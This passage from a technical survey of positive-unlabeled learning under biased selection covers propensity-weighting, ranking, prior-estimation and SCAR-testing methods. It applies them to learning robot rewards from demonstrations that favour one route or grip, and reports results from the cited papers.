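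Bekker and colleagues later tested SAR-EM on eight datasets of text, images and tables, adding four artificial yes-or-no features that determined propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. SAR-EM ranked significantly better than two SCAR methods and than treating unlabeled examples as negative. The SCAR methods sometimes did worse than this uncorrected baseline. A SCAR method is designed to accept the right share of examples, and if it reaches that share by accepting the wrong region, it produces false positives as well as false negatives. For a robot, this would mean a reward that rejects route B and accepts some collisions.

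Selection in both experiments resembles a demonstrator's habits, because the features that drive it have little to do with what makes an example positive. But the experimenters told the algorithm which features those were, while an engineer with recordings of a person would have to guess. De Block and Bekker (2022), in *Bagging Propensity Weighting*, aim to make the weighting more robust by bagging, which combines classifiers trained on random resamples of the data.

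### When the data determine the propensity

Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, object that SAR-EM maximizes the likelihood of the observed labels, but infinitely many pairs of f and e achieve the same likelihood. They ask which assumptions leave only one pair. Most of the usual assumptions in PU learning, such as irreducibility or the existence of a region that contains only positives, are too weak if e may take any form.

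*Local certainty* is sufficient, which in their usage means that the features always determine the class. (Bekker and Davis use the same term for the weaker condition that some region contains only positives.) For every positive x, P(y = 1 | x) is then 1, so the chance of a label, g(x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), equals e(x). The output of a classifier that separates labeled from unlabeled examples is therefore the propensity.

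This works for the two routes even if nobody knows the demonstrator's habits. The ratio of demonstration share to rollout share is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for route A and 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for route B, so A's propensity is nine times B's. Weighting each demonstration by the inverse of its route's ratio again restores the even split. The average of these weights over the demonstrations, 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, equals the class prior.

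This method's weakness is that it treats every demonstrated behavior as fully acceptable. Suppose that one of 50 demonstrations is a collision included by mistake. Collisions make up 2% of the demonstrations and 40% of the rollouts, so that demonstration gets a weight of 20, the estimated prior rises to 1, and every collision counts as acceptable.

When the classes overlap, Gerych and colleagues instead assume that e(x) = k · P(y = 1 | x), so the demonstrator shows clearer cases proportionally more often. If some behavior is certainly acceptable, k is the highest value of g, and e(x) = √(k · g(x)). Suppose a demonstrator shows 40% of centered grips, which always work, and 28% of the successful edge grips, which work 70% of the time. For edge grips, g is 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196, and the formula gives e = √(0.4 × 0.196) = 0.28, the rate at which the demonstrator shows successful edge grips.

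The assumption that g rises with P(y = 1 | x) is not enough on its own to recover e. A value of g = 0.25 could come from a 50% chance of being acceptable and a 50% chance of a label, or from chances of about 63% and 40%. The assumption can be enough to rank behaviors, which is why some methods do without propensities. For example, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) adjust the classifier's cutoff in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*.

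The proportional rule is a special case of the probabilistic gap assumption, and like that assumption, it fails when demonstrators choose out of habit. If a demonstrator habitually shows route B one ninth as often as route A, though both are safe, the rule treats part of the difference as a difference in quality and gives route B only a √(1/9) = 1/3 chance of being acceptable.

Gerych and colleagues tested both formulas on simulated labels. In one experiment they sorted the positives into 20 groups and gave each group a random propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, which resembles arbitrary habit. On photographs of everyday objects, the average error in the estimated propensity was 0.13 for the certainty formula, 0.20 for SAR-EM and 0.30 for a constant propensity. On restaurant and shop reviews, the errors were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.25. The classifiers trained with these propensities differed more on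 a dataset of candidate pulsars, where the error rate was 4% with the certainty formula, 10% with SAR-EM and 43% with the constant. On a dataset of yeast proteins, all three error rates were between 44% and 46%.

They then made about 30% of the data overlap and let the propensity follow the proportional rule. The certainty formula had the second-lowest propensity error, but on census data the classifier trained with it was wrong 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the proportional formula and 26% for SAR-EM. An engineer who wrongly assumes that the recording is enough to tell whether a run is acceptable can therefore end up with a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

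### Neural estimates and the double logistic model

*PUe* extends propensity weighting to neural networks. Wang and colleagues train a network to separate labeled from unlabeled examples, with a penalty that keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labeled examples. Without the penalty, a flexible network memorizes the labels and outputs 1 for every labeled example. The resulting weights then go into an existing PU loss. Because the network estimates g(x) rather than e(x), *PUe* also assumes that labeled examples are certain to be positive. That assumption is reasonable for the vehicle photographs in the paper. For a grip that works half the time, the network would output half the true propensity, which would double the weight.

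Their most informative experiment varies the bias while keeping the number of labels fixed. The positives are 1,000 labeled photographs from four classes of vehicle, and the base method is Dist-PU, which uses the class prior to counter a classifier's tendency to predict negatives. The last column gives the effective sample size of the 1,000 labels, assuming the four classes are equally common.

| Shares of the four classes among the labels | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with estimated weights | Effective number of labels |
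|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 1,000 |
| 10%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 632 |
| 72%, 15%, 10%, 3% | 84.5% | 87.0% | 311 |
| 8%, 86%, 2%, 4% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 180 |

Weighting recovers part of the performance lost to the bias. The gain is 2.5 points in the third row and only 1.4 in the fourth, where one class has about 20 labeled photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to propensities close to zero. Most of these differences are between one and three times the spread across the six repetitions.

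JERM, the joint method of Rejchel and colleagues, replaces the certainty assumption with the assumption that both functions are logistic, meaning that each turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues introduced this model in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) and proved that the data determine the two functions, but not which is which. Because g is their product, swapping them changes nothing observable. For example, a model in which distance from the table makes a crossing more likely to be acceptable and speed makes it more likely to be shown fits exactly as well as a model with the two features swapped.

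To tell the acceptability curve f from the selection curve e, Rejchel and colleagues assume that acceptability depends more strongly on the features than selection does, though they concede that nobody can check this in practice. Their algorithm finds the unlabeled example closest to each labeled one and calls these neighbors spies. Using its current estimate of e, it fits f so that the product of f and e predicts the labels. It then collects the examples that are probably positive, which are the labeled ones, the spies, and every unlabeled example whose estimated chance of being positive is at least as high as the lowest among the spies. It fits e on this collection alone and repeats.

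On 20 datasets with 30% of the positives labeled by a logistic rule, JERM clearly beat SAR-EM on 18 and tied on 2. It clearly beat the proportional formula of Gerych and colleagues on 13 and tied on 7. When positives were labeled at random, the older method of Furmańczyk and colleagues did slightly better than JERM, with five clear wins, three losses and 12 ties.

These experiments provide less evidence about habits than they appear to. In all three biased settings, the simulated labeler's propensity rises with the same weighted sum of features that best predicts the true class, so the labeler prefers clear cases. None of the settings includes a labeler who shows one behavior but avoids another that is just as good.

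### Operator, starting state and equipment

A demonstrator's habits, the mug's starting position, and the equipment all influence what she demonstrates. A feature can serve as a propensity attribute only if the rollouts have it too, because the learner compares demonstrations and rollouts that share its value.

The starting state passes this test, and the collectors often set it themselves. If 80 of 100 demonstrations start with the mug on the left and the rollouts start equally often on each side, the engineer can treat the sides as two strata. Each stratum needs its own class prior because the agent may succeed more often on one side. This corrects for the shortage of demonstrations on the right, but not for the demonstrator's habits within a side. If the demonstrator always uses the handle when the mug is on the left, a rim grip there still has a propensity of zero.

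The operator's identity fails the test because no person steers a rollout. Operator identity can work in a pool of only human runs, such as when a supervisor approves some recordings from six operators and leaves the rest unmarked. Among equipment variables, table height and camera position also apply to rollouts, but the control device and the operator's screen do not.

Operator identity can also help identify matters of taste. If two people use different routes and both sets of demonstrations are acceptable, the choice between the routes is at least partly a matter of taste. An engineer could then name the route as the propensity attribute, if a program can recognize routes in the rollouts. This would be straightforward in benchmarks such as D3IL, which list the ways to succeed in advance.

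Slow operators produce longer runs, which gives them extra influence on a discriminator that classifies single states. Weighting each state by one over the length of its run removes this selection effect exactly, without any estimation.

The evidence for all these estimators comes from classifying documents, images and rows of tables. The experimenters removed labels by a known rule, except in one medical dataset in *PUe*, where the rule that selected the labels is unknown. None of the experiments trains a policy on the scores. In imitation, the unlabeled data would change as the agent learns, and the agent would seek out whatever the classifier overrates. A small error in a weight could therefore matter more for a reward than for a classifier that only sorts documents.

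### Behavior the demonstrator never shows

Every method above assumes that e(x) is greater than zero for all acceptable behavior. Coudray and colleagues divide by e_m, and logistic curves never reach zero. Suppose the demonstrator always takes route A. Route B has no demonstrations to weight, so it enters the risk only through the rollouts, as 0.3 · ℓ₀, while collisions enter as 0.4 · ℓ₀. A score of 0 minimizes each term. The data would be the same if the designer considered every B run a failure.

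The estimators settle this tie by assumption or by their starting point. The certainty formula gives route B a propensity of 0, and because Gerych and colleagues assume that all positives have positive propensities, they take a zero to mean that the behavior is unacceptable. In SAR-EM with the route as a propensity attribute, e for route B drops to 0 after one round. Step 2 then returns ŷ = f, so later rounds leave the current guess about route B unchanged, and the result depends on the initial guess. The same is true of collisions.

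A classifier can still accept route B by generalizing. If its only input is the robot's distance from the table, a B crossing looks like an A crossing and gets a high score. If its inputs include the robot's position in the room, B crossings lie in a region without demonstrations and will probably score low. This result depends on the choice of inputs or network, and the weights don't affect it.

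An engineer often cannot tell whether a propensity is zero or just small. A demonstrator who takes route B 6% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of never taking it in 50 demonstrations. More recordings would eventually include route B in that case, but not if she avoids it altogether. Asking her to take route B once would show that it is acceptable. But giving the routes equal shares would then require weighting that single crossing as much as the other 50 combined, and the 51 demonstrations would carry only about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

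## Corrections that do not estimate the chance of selection

Several methods correct for biased selection without estimating the chance of selection. Each relies instead on a different assumption or on extra data, and some suit demonstrations better than others.

### Ranking behaviors and moving the cutoff

A demonstrator's preferences change the gap between two behaviors' scores but may preserve their order. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, assume that examples more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labeled. Sorting examples by their chance of being labeled then also sorts them by their chance of being positive, even though the two chances differ.

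The method estimates the density ratio r(x) = f_l(x) / f(x), a behavior's share of the demonstrations divided by its share of the rollouts. It accepts rollouts in descending order of this ratio until the accepted share equals the class prior.

In the route example, the demonstrations divide 90/10 between routes A and B, and the rollouts divide 30/30/40 among A, B and collisions. The ratios of demonstration share to rollout share are therefore 3 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for collisions. With the true prior of 0.6, the method accepts the 60% of rollouts with the highest ratios. These are all the A and B crossings and none of the collisions, so the ninefold gap between the ratios for A and B doesn't change which rollouts it accepts.

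The best GAIL discriminator already gives this ranking, because its output is D = r / (1 + r), which is 0.75 for route A and 0.25 for route B. A safety filter with a cutoff of 0.5 blocks route B, while a cutoff of 0.2 allows both routes.

The result then depends on the prior. Because the demonstrations are biased, the usual estimate from these data is 1/3. With that value, the method accepts all the A crossings but only one in nine of the B crossings. The correct cutoff also changes as the agent learns. If the rollouts improve to 45% A, 45% B and 10% collisions, an engineer who still accepts the top 60% rejects two thirds of the B crossings.

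An engineer could estimate the prior by having a person check a random sample of rollouts. A hundred checks would give it to within about five percentage points. But they would also supply about 60 acceptable runs that satisfy SCAR, which would make the correction unnecessary. The ranking method is therefore most useful when someone knows the success rate but not which runs succeeded.

Strictly speaking, the route example violates the assumption of Kato and colleagues, because the two routes are equally safe but the demonstrator prefers one. Their method still works because it only needs to rank every acceptable behavior above every unacceptable one. Failures never get labels, so if the recorded features determine whether a run is acceptable, this ranking holds for any demonstrator who shows each acceptable behavior at least occasionally.

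The supervisor's labeling habits cause errors when the features don't settle whether a rollout succeeded. Suppose the supervisor labels 40% of the good handle grips and 10% of the good rim grips. Of all rollouts, 25% use a firm handle grip and 25% a firm rim grip, both of which always work. Another 30% use a loose handle grip, which works half the time, and in the remaining 20% the arm never lifts the mug, so the prior is 0.65. The chance of a label is 0.4 for the firm handle grip, 0.2 for the loose one and 0.1 for the firm rim grip, so the method accepts every loose handle grip and rejects 60% of the rim grips.

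A behavior with zero propensity gets the same ratio as the failures. If the demonstrator never takes route B, B crossings and collisions both have a ratio of 0, but the method still has to accept 60% of the rollouts. The A crossings fill half of that quota, and the method cannot distinguish B crossings from collisions when it fills the other half. A random choice would accept 43% of each.

### Estimating the class prior from biased labels

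*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measures how much selection bias lowers an estimate of the class prior. The data were photographs of clothing, and the positives were trousers, coats and sneakers, which together made up 30% of the images. The researchers kept the number of labeled images at 3,000 and increased the proportion of trousers among them, with equal numbers of coats and sneakers. The table compares a standard method's estimates with the largest prior that would fit the labels if no two classes looked alike.

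| Labeled trousers per labeled coat | Estimated prior | Largest prior that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.12 |

The estimates follow the calculated values closely enough to suggest the same cause as in the route example. The estimator treats the shortage of labeled coats as a shortage of acceptable coats.

Chen and colleagues' own method doesn't use a class prior. For any classifier Φ, weighting the unlabeled data by Φ(x) gives a guess at the distribution of positives, and training brings this guess as close as possible to the labeled examples. The loss is

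log E_rollouts[Φ] − E_demos[log Φ].

Multiplying Φ by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the method sets the scale by making the highest output equal to 1. This assumes that some behavior is certain to be acceptable.

Leaving out the prior does not remove the bias, because the derivation still assumes SCAR. The function that minimizes the loss is proportional to the density ratio. In the route example it gives 1 for route A, 0.11 for route B and 0 for collisions, the same values the PU formula gives with the biased prior of 1/3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method accepts route B if the demonstrator favors route A by no more than two to one.

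Chen and colleagues prove a bound for mild bias. If the labeled density always lies between c₁ and c₂ times the true density of positives, and some inputs are certain to be positive, the error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most c₂/c₁ − 1. A 55/45 split between the routes gives a bound of 0.22. The 90/10 split gives 8, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

In the clothing test, unequal labels affected their method less than they affected the methods that estimate a prior. Part of the reason may be a regularizer that blends labeled with unlabeled images and penalizes low scores for the blends, so scores fall gradually outside the labeled examples. The floored PU loss that Xu and Denil used for imitation also performed well when given the true prior, as it is in the route example.

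PULSNAR is a method designed to estimate the prior correctly under biased selection. It divides the labeled positives into clusters, estimates the share of the unlabeled data that belongs with each cluster, and adds up the shares. If the clusters in the route example are the two routes, the largest share that fits is 0.3 for each, and the total is the true prior of 0.6. The number of demonstrations in each cluster doesn't affect this result, so the estimate is correct even if the demonstrations strongly favor route A. Accepting the top 60% of rollouts by density ratio would then recover route B.

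This assumption is fairly natural for demonstrations, since a person often has a few distinct habitual ways of doing a task. It fails if the clustering merges the two routes, which is a real risk when only 5 of 50 demonstrations take route B. If the clusters overlap, the method counts some rollouts twice and the estimate is too high. A route that nobody demonstrated forms no cluster, so it is missing from the total.

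### Holding the failures fixed

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, use the labeled positives mainly to learn what failure looks like, whereas every method so far learns what is acceptable from the demonstrations. They let the labeled positives differ from the current positives in any way, but assume that the negatives always come from the same distribution.

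The method needs two unlabeled sets, a source set and a target set, and the class prior of each. The target set holds the data that the classifier has to classify. The labeled positives must be representative of the positives in the source set, but they don't have to be representative of those in the target set. For the robot, the target set is the agent's rollouts, and the source set could be the operator's own unsorted practice runs. Suppose that 45% of the practice runs take route A, 5% take route B and 50% hit the table. The good runs then have the same 90/10 split as the demonstrations.

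The main version of the method has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary PU classifier on the demonstrations and the practice runs, and use it to estimate the chance that each practice run is a failure.
2. Weight each practice run by that chance. The weighted runs stand in for a sample of failures, which here are all collisions.
3. Train the final classifier on these failures and the rollouts, using the PU risk with the two classes swapped. The loss on acceptable runs is the loss on all rollouts minus the failures' share of it.

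In the route example, failures make up 40% of the rollouts. Subtracting 0.4 times the collisions from a 30/30/40 mixture leaves 30% A and 30% B, so both routes score 1. The result is the same if the operator never takes route B, in practice or in demonstrations, because the third step uses only the failures. No other method in this section can use the data to accept a route that was never demonstrated. If she sometimes takes route B in practice but never includes it among the demonstrations, the first step counts those crossings as failures. In the practice runs above, they are only about a tenth of the supposed failures, so the method subtracts about 0.04 from route B's 0.30, and the route still scores close to 0.9. The classifier would reject route B only if its crossings made up a much larger share of the supposed failures.

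Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on images and email, averaging the error rates over 100 trials. The last column gives the error of a classifier trained on the true labels of the target data.

| Positives to recognize | Labeled positives | Fixed-failure method | Floored PU loss | Target labels known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits | All odd digits | 11.6% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Odd digits | 7 and 9 | 8.3% | 35.1% | 2.8% |
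| Digits 5 and 7 | 1 and 3 | 3.1% | 30.9% | 1.1% |
| Planes and cars | Cats and dogs | 11.2% | 47.5% | 7.7% |
| Spam from 2007 | Spam from 2005 | 25.1% | 40.5% | 0.6% |

Labeled cats and dogs can help to find planes and cars because the negatives in that task are deer and horses. We can use the cats and dogs to identify the deer and horses among the unlabeled source photographs, and anything else in the target set must be positive. When there is no bias to correct, the correction has twice the error of the ordinary method, as shown in the first row.

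In the last row the negatives changed too. The legitimate email from 2005 came from Enron, and most of the legitimate email from 2007 came from a university server. The fixed-failure method still beat the floored PU loss, but it misclassified a quarter of the emails, while a classifier given the correct labels misclassified fewer than one in a hundred.

An agent's failures are likely to change as well. Training removes the common failures first, so the proportions shift even if no new kind of failure appears. Suppose 90% of the failures in the practice runs are table collisions and 10% are chair collisions. The agent has since learned to hit the table less often, and its rollouts are 30% A, 30% B, 20% table collisions and 20% chair collisions. The method subtracts 0.36 from the table collisions and 0.04 from the chair collisions. This leaves 0.16 of the 0.20 for chair collisions, so the classifier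 treats hitting a chair as 80% likely to be acceptable.

This error is worse than the one the method corrects. Scoring route B too low deprives the agent of a good option, but scoring chair collisions at 0.8 trains it to hit chairs, and a safety filter with the same scores would allow those collisions. However, the subtraction leaves an impossible value of −0.16 on table collisions, which an engineer could notice if they looked for it. The method replaces a negative estimate of the loss with its absolute value to guard against overfitting.

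Hammoudeh and Lowd explain why some assumption of this kind is necessary. Ordinary PU learning on the latest rollouts is enough if only the failures change, but learning is impossible without more data or assumptions if the successes and failures both change without restriction. A learning agent usually changes both, so the assumption can be only approximately true. It is more plausible for the failures of two successive versions of one agent than for those of a person and an agent. A supervisor could check a random sample of one batch of rollouts and mark the successes, and the next few batches could serve as target sets until the failures had drifted too far.

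*Deep Generative Positive-Unlabeled Learning under Selection Bias* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2020) derives a PU risk that doesn't assume SCAR and trains the classifier with artificial examples of unlabeled positives. For a robot, the generator might have to produce rim grips from demonstrations that contain mostly handle grips. It might manage this by combining features that vary separately in the recordings. But if nobody demonstrated route B, the demonstrations alone would not lead a generator to produce B crossings rather than collisions.

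### Confidence scores and exposure records

The people who supply demonstrations can often also say how confident they are that each one is good. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* uses such a score for each labeled example, the probability r(x) that an example with those features is positive. It trains a classifier to estimate g(x), the probability that an example is labeled, and weights each labeled example by r(x)/g(x). This is the same as weighting by 1/e(x), but the method doesn't need to model how the labeler selects examples. Because it aims only to rank examples well, it doesn't need the class prior during training.

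The certainty formula of Gerych and colleagues is the special case in which every r(x) is 1. It gave a weight of 20 to a single collision among 50 demonstrations. If a reviewer rated that recording's r(x) at 5%, its weight would fall to 1.

The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. The labeled examples have a density proportional to g(x)f(x), so weighting them by r(x)/g(x) gives a density proportional to r(x)f(x). Sorting by r(x) is the best way to rank this weighted population above the unlabeled data. An overconfident reviewer therefore produces the same ranking as a perfectly calibrated one, as long as she puts the examples in the right order.

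The experiments measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% were positive. One positive in ten was labeled, which gave 25 to 100 labeled examples, and some kinds of positive were more likely to be labeled than others. The confidence scores came from a classifier in the first six rows of the table and from averaging several people's labels in the last two.

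| Data | Confidence method | Same method, all scores set to 1 | AUC method that assumes SCAR | Order-preserving method | Unlabeled treated as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.858 |
| Clothing | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| House numbers | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| Small photographs | 0.864 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.801 |
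| Diabetes records | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.736 |
| Blood data | 0.551 | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.545 | 0.541 |
| Clothing, human scores | 0.829 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.824 | 0.782 |
| Small photographs, human scores | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.478 |

The scores helped most when they came from a classifier. To test the estimator under controlled conditions, the experiment used a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled examples, twice the size of the training set. An engineer with 10,000 checked rollouts could train a reward on them directly. With human scores, the method did about as well as it did without scores. On the photographs, this was because people were nearly certain about almost every labeled image.

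The order-preserving method and the plain classifier in the last column are both meant to learn the same ranking, since ranking examples by density ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the chance of a label. The differences of up to 6 points must come from how each method trains its network. AUC also doesn't measure the order-preserving method's cutoff, which is the part that recovers route B.

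Knowing the outcome can also distort the scores that reviewers give demonstrations. A reviewer who watches a recording of a successful edge grip will probably rate it at 100%, because the mug ended up on the shelf. The method needs the share of similar edge grips that succeed, which may be 70%. Reviewers could supply that number if they saw the recording only up to the moment of the grip. The method also assumes that every acceptable behavior has some chance of a label. A route that nobody demonstrated has no labeled example to score, so the method ranks it with the collisions.

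Exposure records are another kind of extra data. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers a setting in which a user sees an item and then responds to it, and the learner receives only positive responses. A missing label can then mean that the user saw the item and didn't respond positively, or that she never saw it. A record of what she saw distinguishes the two cases.

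This fits a supervisor who reviews rollouts on a screen. Suppose the agent made 100 crossings by route B, the software showed her 10 of them, and she marked all 10 as acceptable. Only 10% of the B crossings are labeled, but she approved every one she saw. Logging which runs appear on her screen takes almost no effort.

Recording which options were available works less well as a correction when a person steers the robot. If engineers record that a trolley blocked route B during every session, the absence of B crossings is no evidence against the route. But if both routes were open and she always took A, treating B as rejected would repeat the original mistake, since she may have been equally happy with either.

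The table compares the methods on what they assume, what they need, and how they treat zero-propensity behavior.

| Method | Assumption in place of SCAR | Extra data needed | Acceptable behavior that nobody demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving ranking | Behaviors that are more likely to be acceptable are more likely to get a label | The true class prior | Ties with failures |
| Variational method | SCAR holds approximately, and some behavior is certainly acceptable | None | Scores 0 |
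| PULSNAR | SCAR holds within each cluster of demonstrations | Enough demonstrations to form each cluster | Missing from the estimated prior |
| Fixed-failure method | Failures have the same distribution in both unlabeled sets | A second unlabeled set and both class priors | Accepted, if it is absent from the source set or rare there |
| Generative modeling | Generated examples resemble the unlabeled positives | None beyond the usual PU data | Accepted only if the generator happens to produce it |
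| Confidence scores | Every acceptable behavior has some chance of a label | A score for each demonstration | Ranks with failures |
| Exposure records | Exposure accounts for the selection | A log of what the person saw or could have done | Left undecided if she had no chance to show it, and at risk of rejection if she did |

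## Checking whether demonstrations are a random sample

If demonstrations are a random sample, correcting for bias only adds noise. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) labeled half of the positives in seven datasets at random. They compared a method that assumes SCAR with LBE, a method that also estimates how labels depend on the features. On small photographs, the SCAR method had 81% accuracy and LBE had 72%. On the other six datasets, their accuracies were within two points, but LBE took 3 to 14 times as long to train. They therefore propose testing the SCAR assumption first.

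### How the test works

The null hypothesis is that the labeled examples have the same feature distribution as all positives, f_l = f₊, which is equivalent to SCAR. This is hard to test because nobody knows which unlabeled examples are positive or how large a difference chance alone would produce. The test uses a single pool of n examples and assumes the pool's class prior π is known.

1. Train a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled examples, and rank the unlabeled ones by its output.
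2. Subtract the number of labeled examples from nπ, the expected number of positives. This gives the number of positives still missing.
3. Add that many of the top-ranked unlabeled examples to the labeled ones. Call the result the presumed positives.
4. Measure the difference T₀ between the labeled examples and the presumed positives.
5. Discard the real labels, label each presumed positive with the same probability c, and measure the difference again. Repeat this 300 times to see what differences arise when SCAR holds.
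6. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the 300 differences are at least as large as T₀.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of the difference between the two sets. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic sums, over all features, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Another measure is the AUC, minus 0.5, of a naive Bayes classifier trained to tell the sets apart. The last two assume that the features are normally distributed, and they raised too many false alarms. One of them rejected SCAR every time on banknote data labeled at random. It worked properly when given the true positives, so the presumed positives caused the error.

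To measure power, the chance of detecting a real violation, they made the probability that a positive example is labeled depend on one feature. In the weaker setting, a positive example is labeled 73% of the time if that feature equals 1 and 27% of the time if it equals −1. In the stronger setting, the figures are 88% and 12%. The table shows how often each test rejected SCAR.

| Data | KS, random labels | KS, weaker bias | KS, stronger bias | Naive Bayes, weaker bias | Naive Bayes, stronger bias |
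|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 0% | 24% | 74% | 2% | 54% |
| Tumor measurements | 0% | 91% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Banknotes | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Image segments | 4% | 40% | 95% | 27% | 83% |
| Small photographs | 5% | 41% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | 2% | 87% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Clothing | 2% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Teisseyre and colleagues recommend the KS statistic, but it missed the stronger bias 43% of the time on small photographs, which resemble a robot's camera images more than banknote measurements do. Power also depends on the kind of bias. When the simulated labeler preferred clear cases, the KS test detected the weaker bias in image segments only 6% of the time, about the same as its false-alarm rate. They consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm, because methods that allow for bias still work on random samples,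 while SCAR methods can fail on biased ones.

### The class prior decides the result

Whether this test detects narrow demonstrations depends on the prior, as the route example shows. A classifier trained on them ranks the missing style low, but that style can still enter the presumed positives under some priors.

Suppose an engineer pools 50 demonstrations with 100 rollouts. Thirty of the rollouts take route A, 30 take route B and 40 hit the table. Step 3 adds as many rollouts as the engineer believes are acceptable.

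| Demonstrations | Rollouts believed acceptable | Presumed positives (A, B, collisions) | Share of A among them | Share of A in demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 A, 5 B | 60 (true) | 75, 35, 0 | 68% | 90% | Rejects SCAR |
| 45 A, 5 B | 33 (estimated) | 75, 8, 0 | 90% | 90% | Passes |
| 50 A | 60 (true) | 80, 13, 17 | 73% | 100% | Rejects SCAR |
| 50 A | 30 (estimated) | 80, 0, 0 | 100% | 100% | Passes |

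With the true prior, the test detects the bias even if the demonstrator never takes route B. The A crossings fill only half of the quota of 60. As with the order-preserving method, a random mixture of B crossings and collisions fills the rest, and neither looks like a demonstration. With the usual estimate of the prior, the quota is small enough for the A crossings to fill it, so the comparison leaves out the B crossings.

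The 90/10 data also fit the alternative room described earlier, where eight out of nine B crossings have some invisible fault and the demonstrator chooses at random. In that room, a test using the prior of 0.6 would raise a false alarm. No test that uses only the demonstrations and rollouts can give the right answer in both rooms. Teisseyre and colleagues found that overestimating the prior harmed their test more than underestimating it, because it caused frequent false alarms. Biased demonstrations push the estimate too low instead, so the test can miss a violation.

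He, Liang and Liu (2026), in *Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior*, test SCAR without knowing the class prior. They build several sets of presumed positives, limit the expected share of negatives in each, run the test on each set and combine the results. They report that this reliably distinguishes random from feature-dependent labeling on synthetic and real data. Their test must also rely on some assumption that rules out one of the two rooms, since both rooms produce identical data.

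Another option is to estimate the prior with the clustering method from Kumar and Lambert's *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023). If the clusters match the routes, the method recovers the true prior from the 90/10 demonstrations and the test rejects SCAR. If nobody demonstrated route B, the estimate is 0.3 and the test does not reject SCAR.

Checking a few rollouts by hand avoids the problem. If a person checks 30 random rollouts and finds 9 good A crossings and 9 good B crossings, she can compare them with the 5 B crossings among 50 demonstrations. If both samples came from the same mix, the good rollouts would include this many B crossings by chance about once in a thousand times. This comparison needs neither a prior nor a classifier.

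### What the test does not compare

The test compares demonstrations with the agent's successes, not with everything the designer would accept. If the agent has learned to take route A nine times in ten, as the demonstrator does, the test passes even with the right prior. Early rollouts, from before the agent has copied the demonstrator's habits, are more informative. A rejection may also come from the agent's habits instead of the demonstrator's, or from a difference that doesn't matter, such as the shape of the distractor blocks in Xu and Denil's lifting task.

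The two better statistics can also miss habits that involve a combination of features. One example is the earlier demonstrator whose route always matches the robot's starting side, when the agent uses both routes equally from both starts. In both sets of data, half of the successes start on each side and half use each route. The KS statistic compares one feature at a time, so it shows no difference even if the presumed positives are exactly right. Naive Bayes shows none either, because it treats the features as independent.

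The test gives false alarms when states within a run are correlated. The proof that it keeps its error rate assumes independent examples, but a discriminator often takes single states as examples. Suppose there are 100 good runs of 200 states each, half by each route, and a supervisor picks 20 runs completely at random. Her share of A crossings will typically differ from half by about 10 percentage points. Step 5 assigns labels at random across all 20,000 states, so the share in its artificial samples typically differs from half by only about 0.7 points. If the states reveal the route, the test will reject her random sample unless she picked exactly ten runs of each kind, which happens about one time in five.

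An engineer can fix this by assigning the artificial labels to whole runs. The test then has 20 labeled examples instead of 4,000, and only a split at least as uneven as about 15 to 5 would count as evidence of bias.

### Two simpler signs

An estimated probability above 1, like the 1.8 for route A in the earlier calculation, indicates a violation without a formal test. In a single pool, the chance of a label, g(x), is e(x) times a probability, so it can't exceed e(x). If the labeled share of some kind of run exceeds c, the demonstrator must show that kind more often than average. In the pool above, 60% of the A runs have labels, while c is 50/110, or 45%.

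This sign also depends on an independent value for the prior, because the usual estimate removes the excess. The check needs runs that the classifier didn't train on, since a network that has memorized its labeled examples outputs values near 1 for all of them. The sign's absence is only weak evidence that the demonstrations are a random sample. For example, the rollouts might be 30% good A crossings, 30% A crossings with an invisible fault, 30% good B crossings and 10% collisions. If 90% of the demonstrations take route A and 10% take route B, the SCAR formula gives 0.9 for route A and 0.2 for route B. Both numbers look reasonable, but every B crossing is acceptable.

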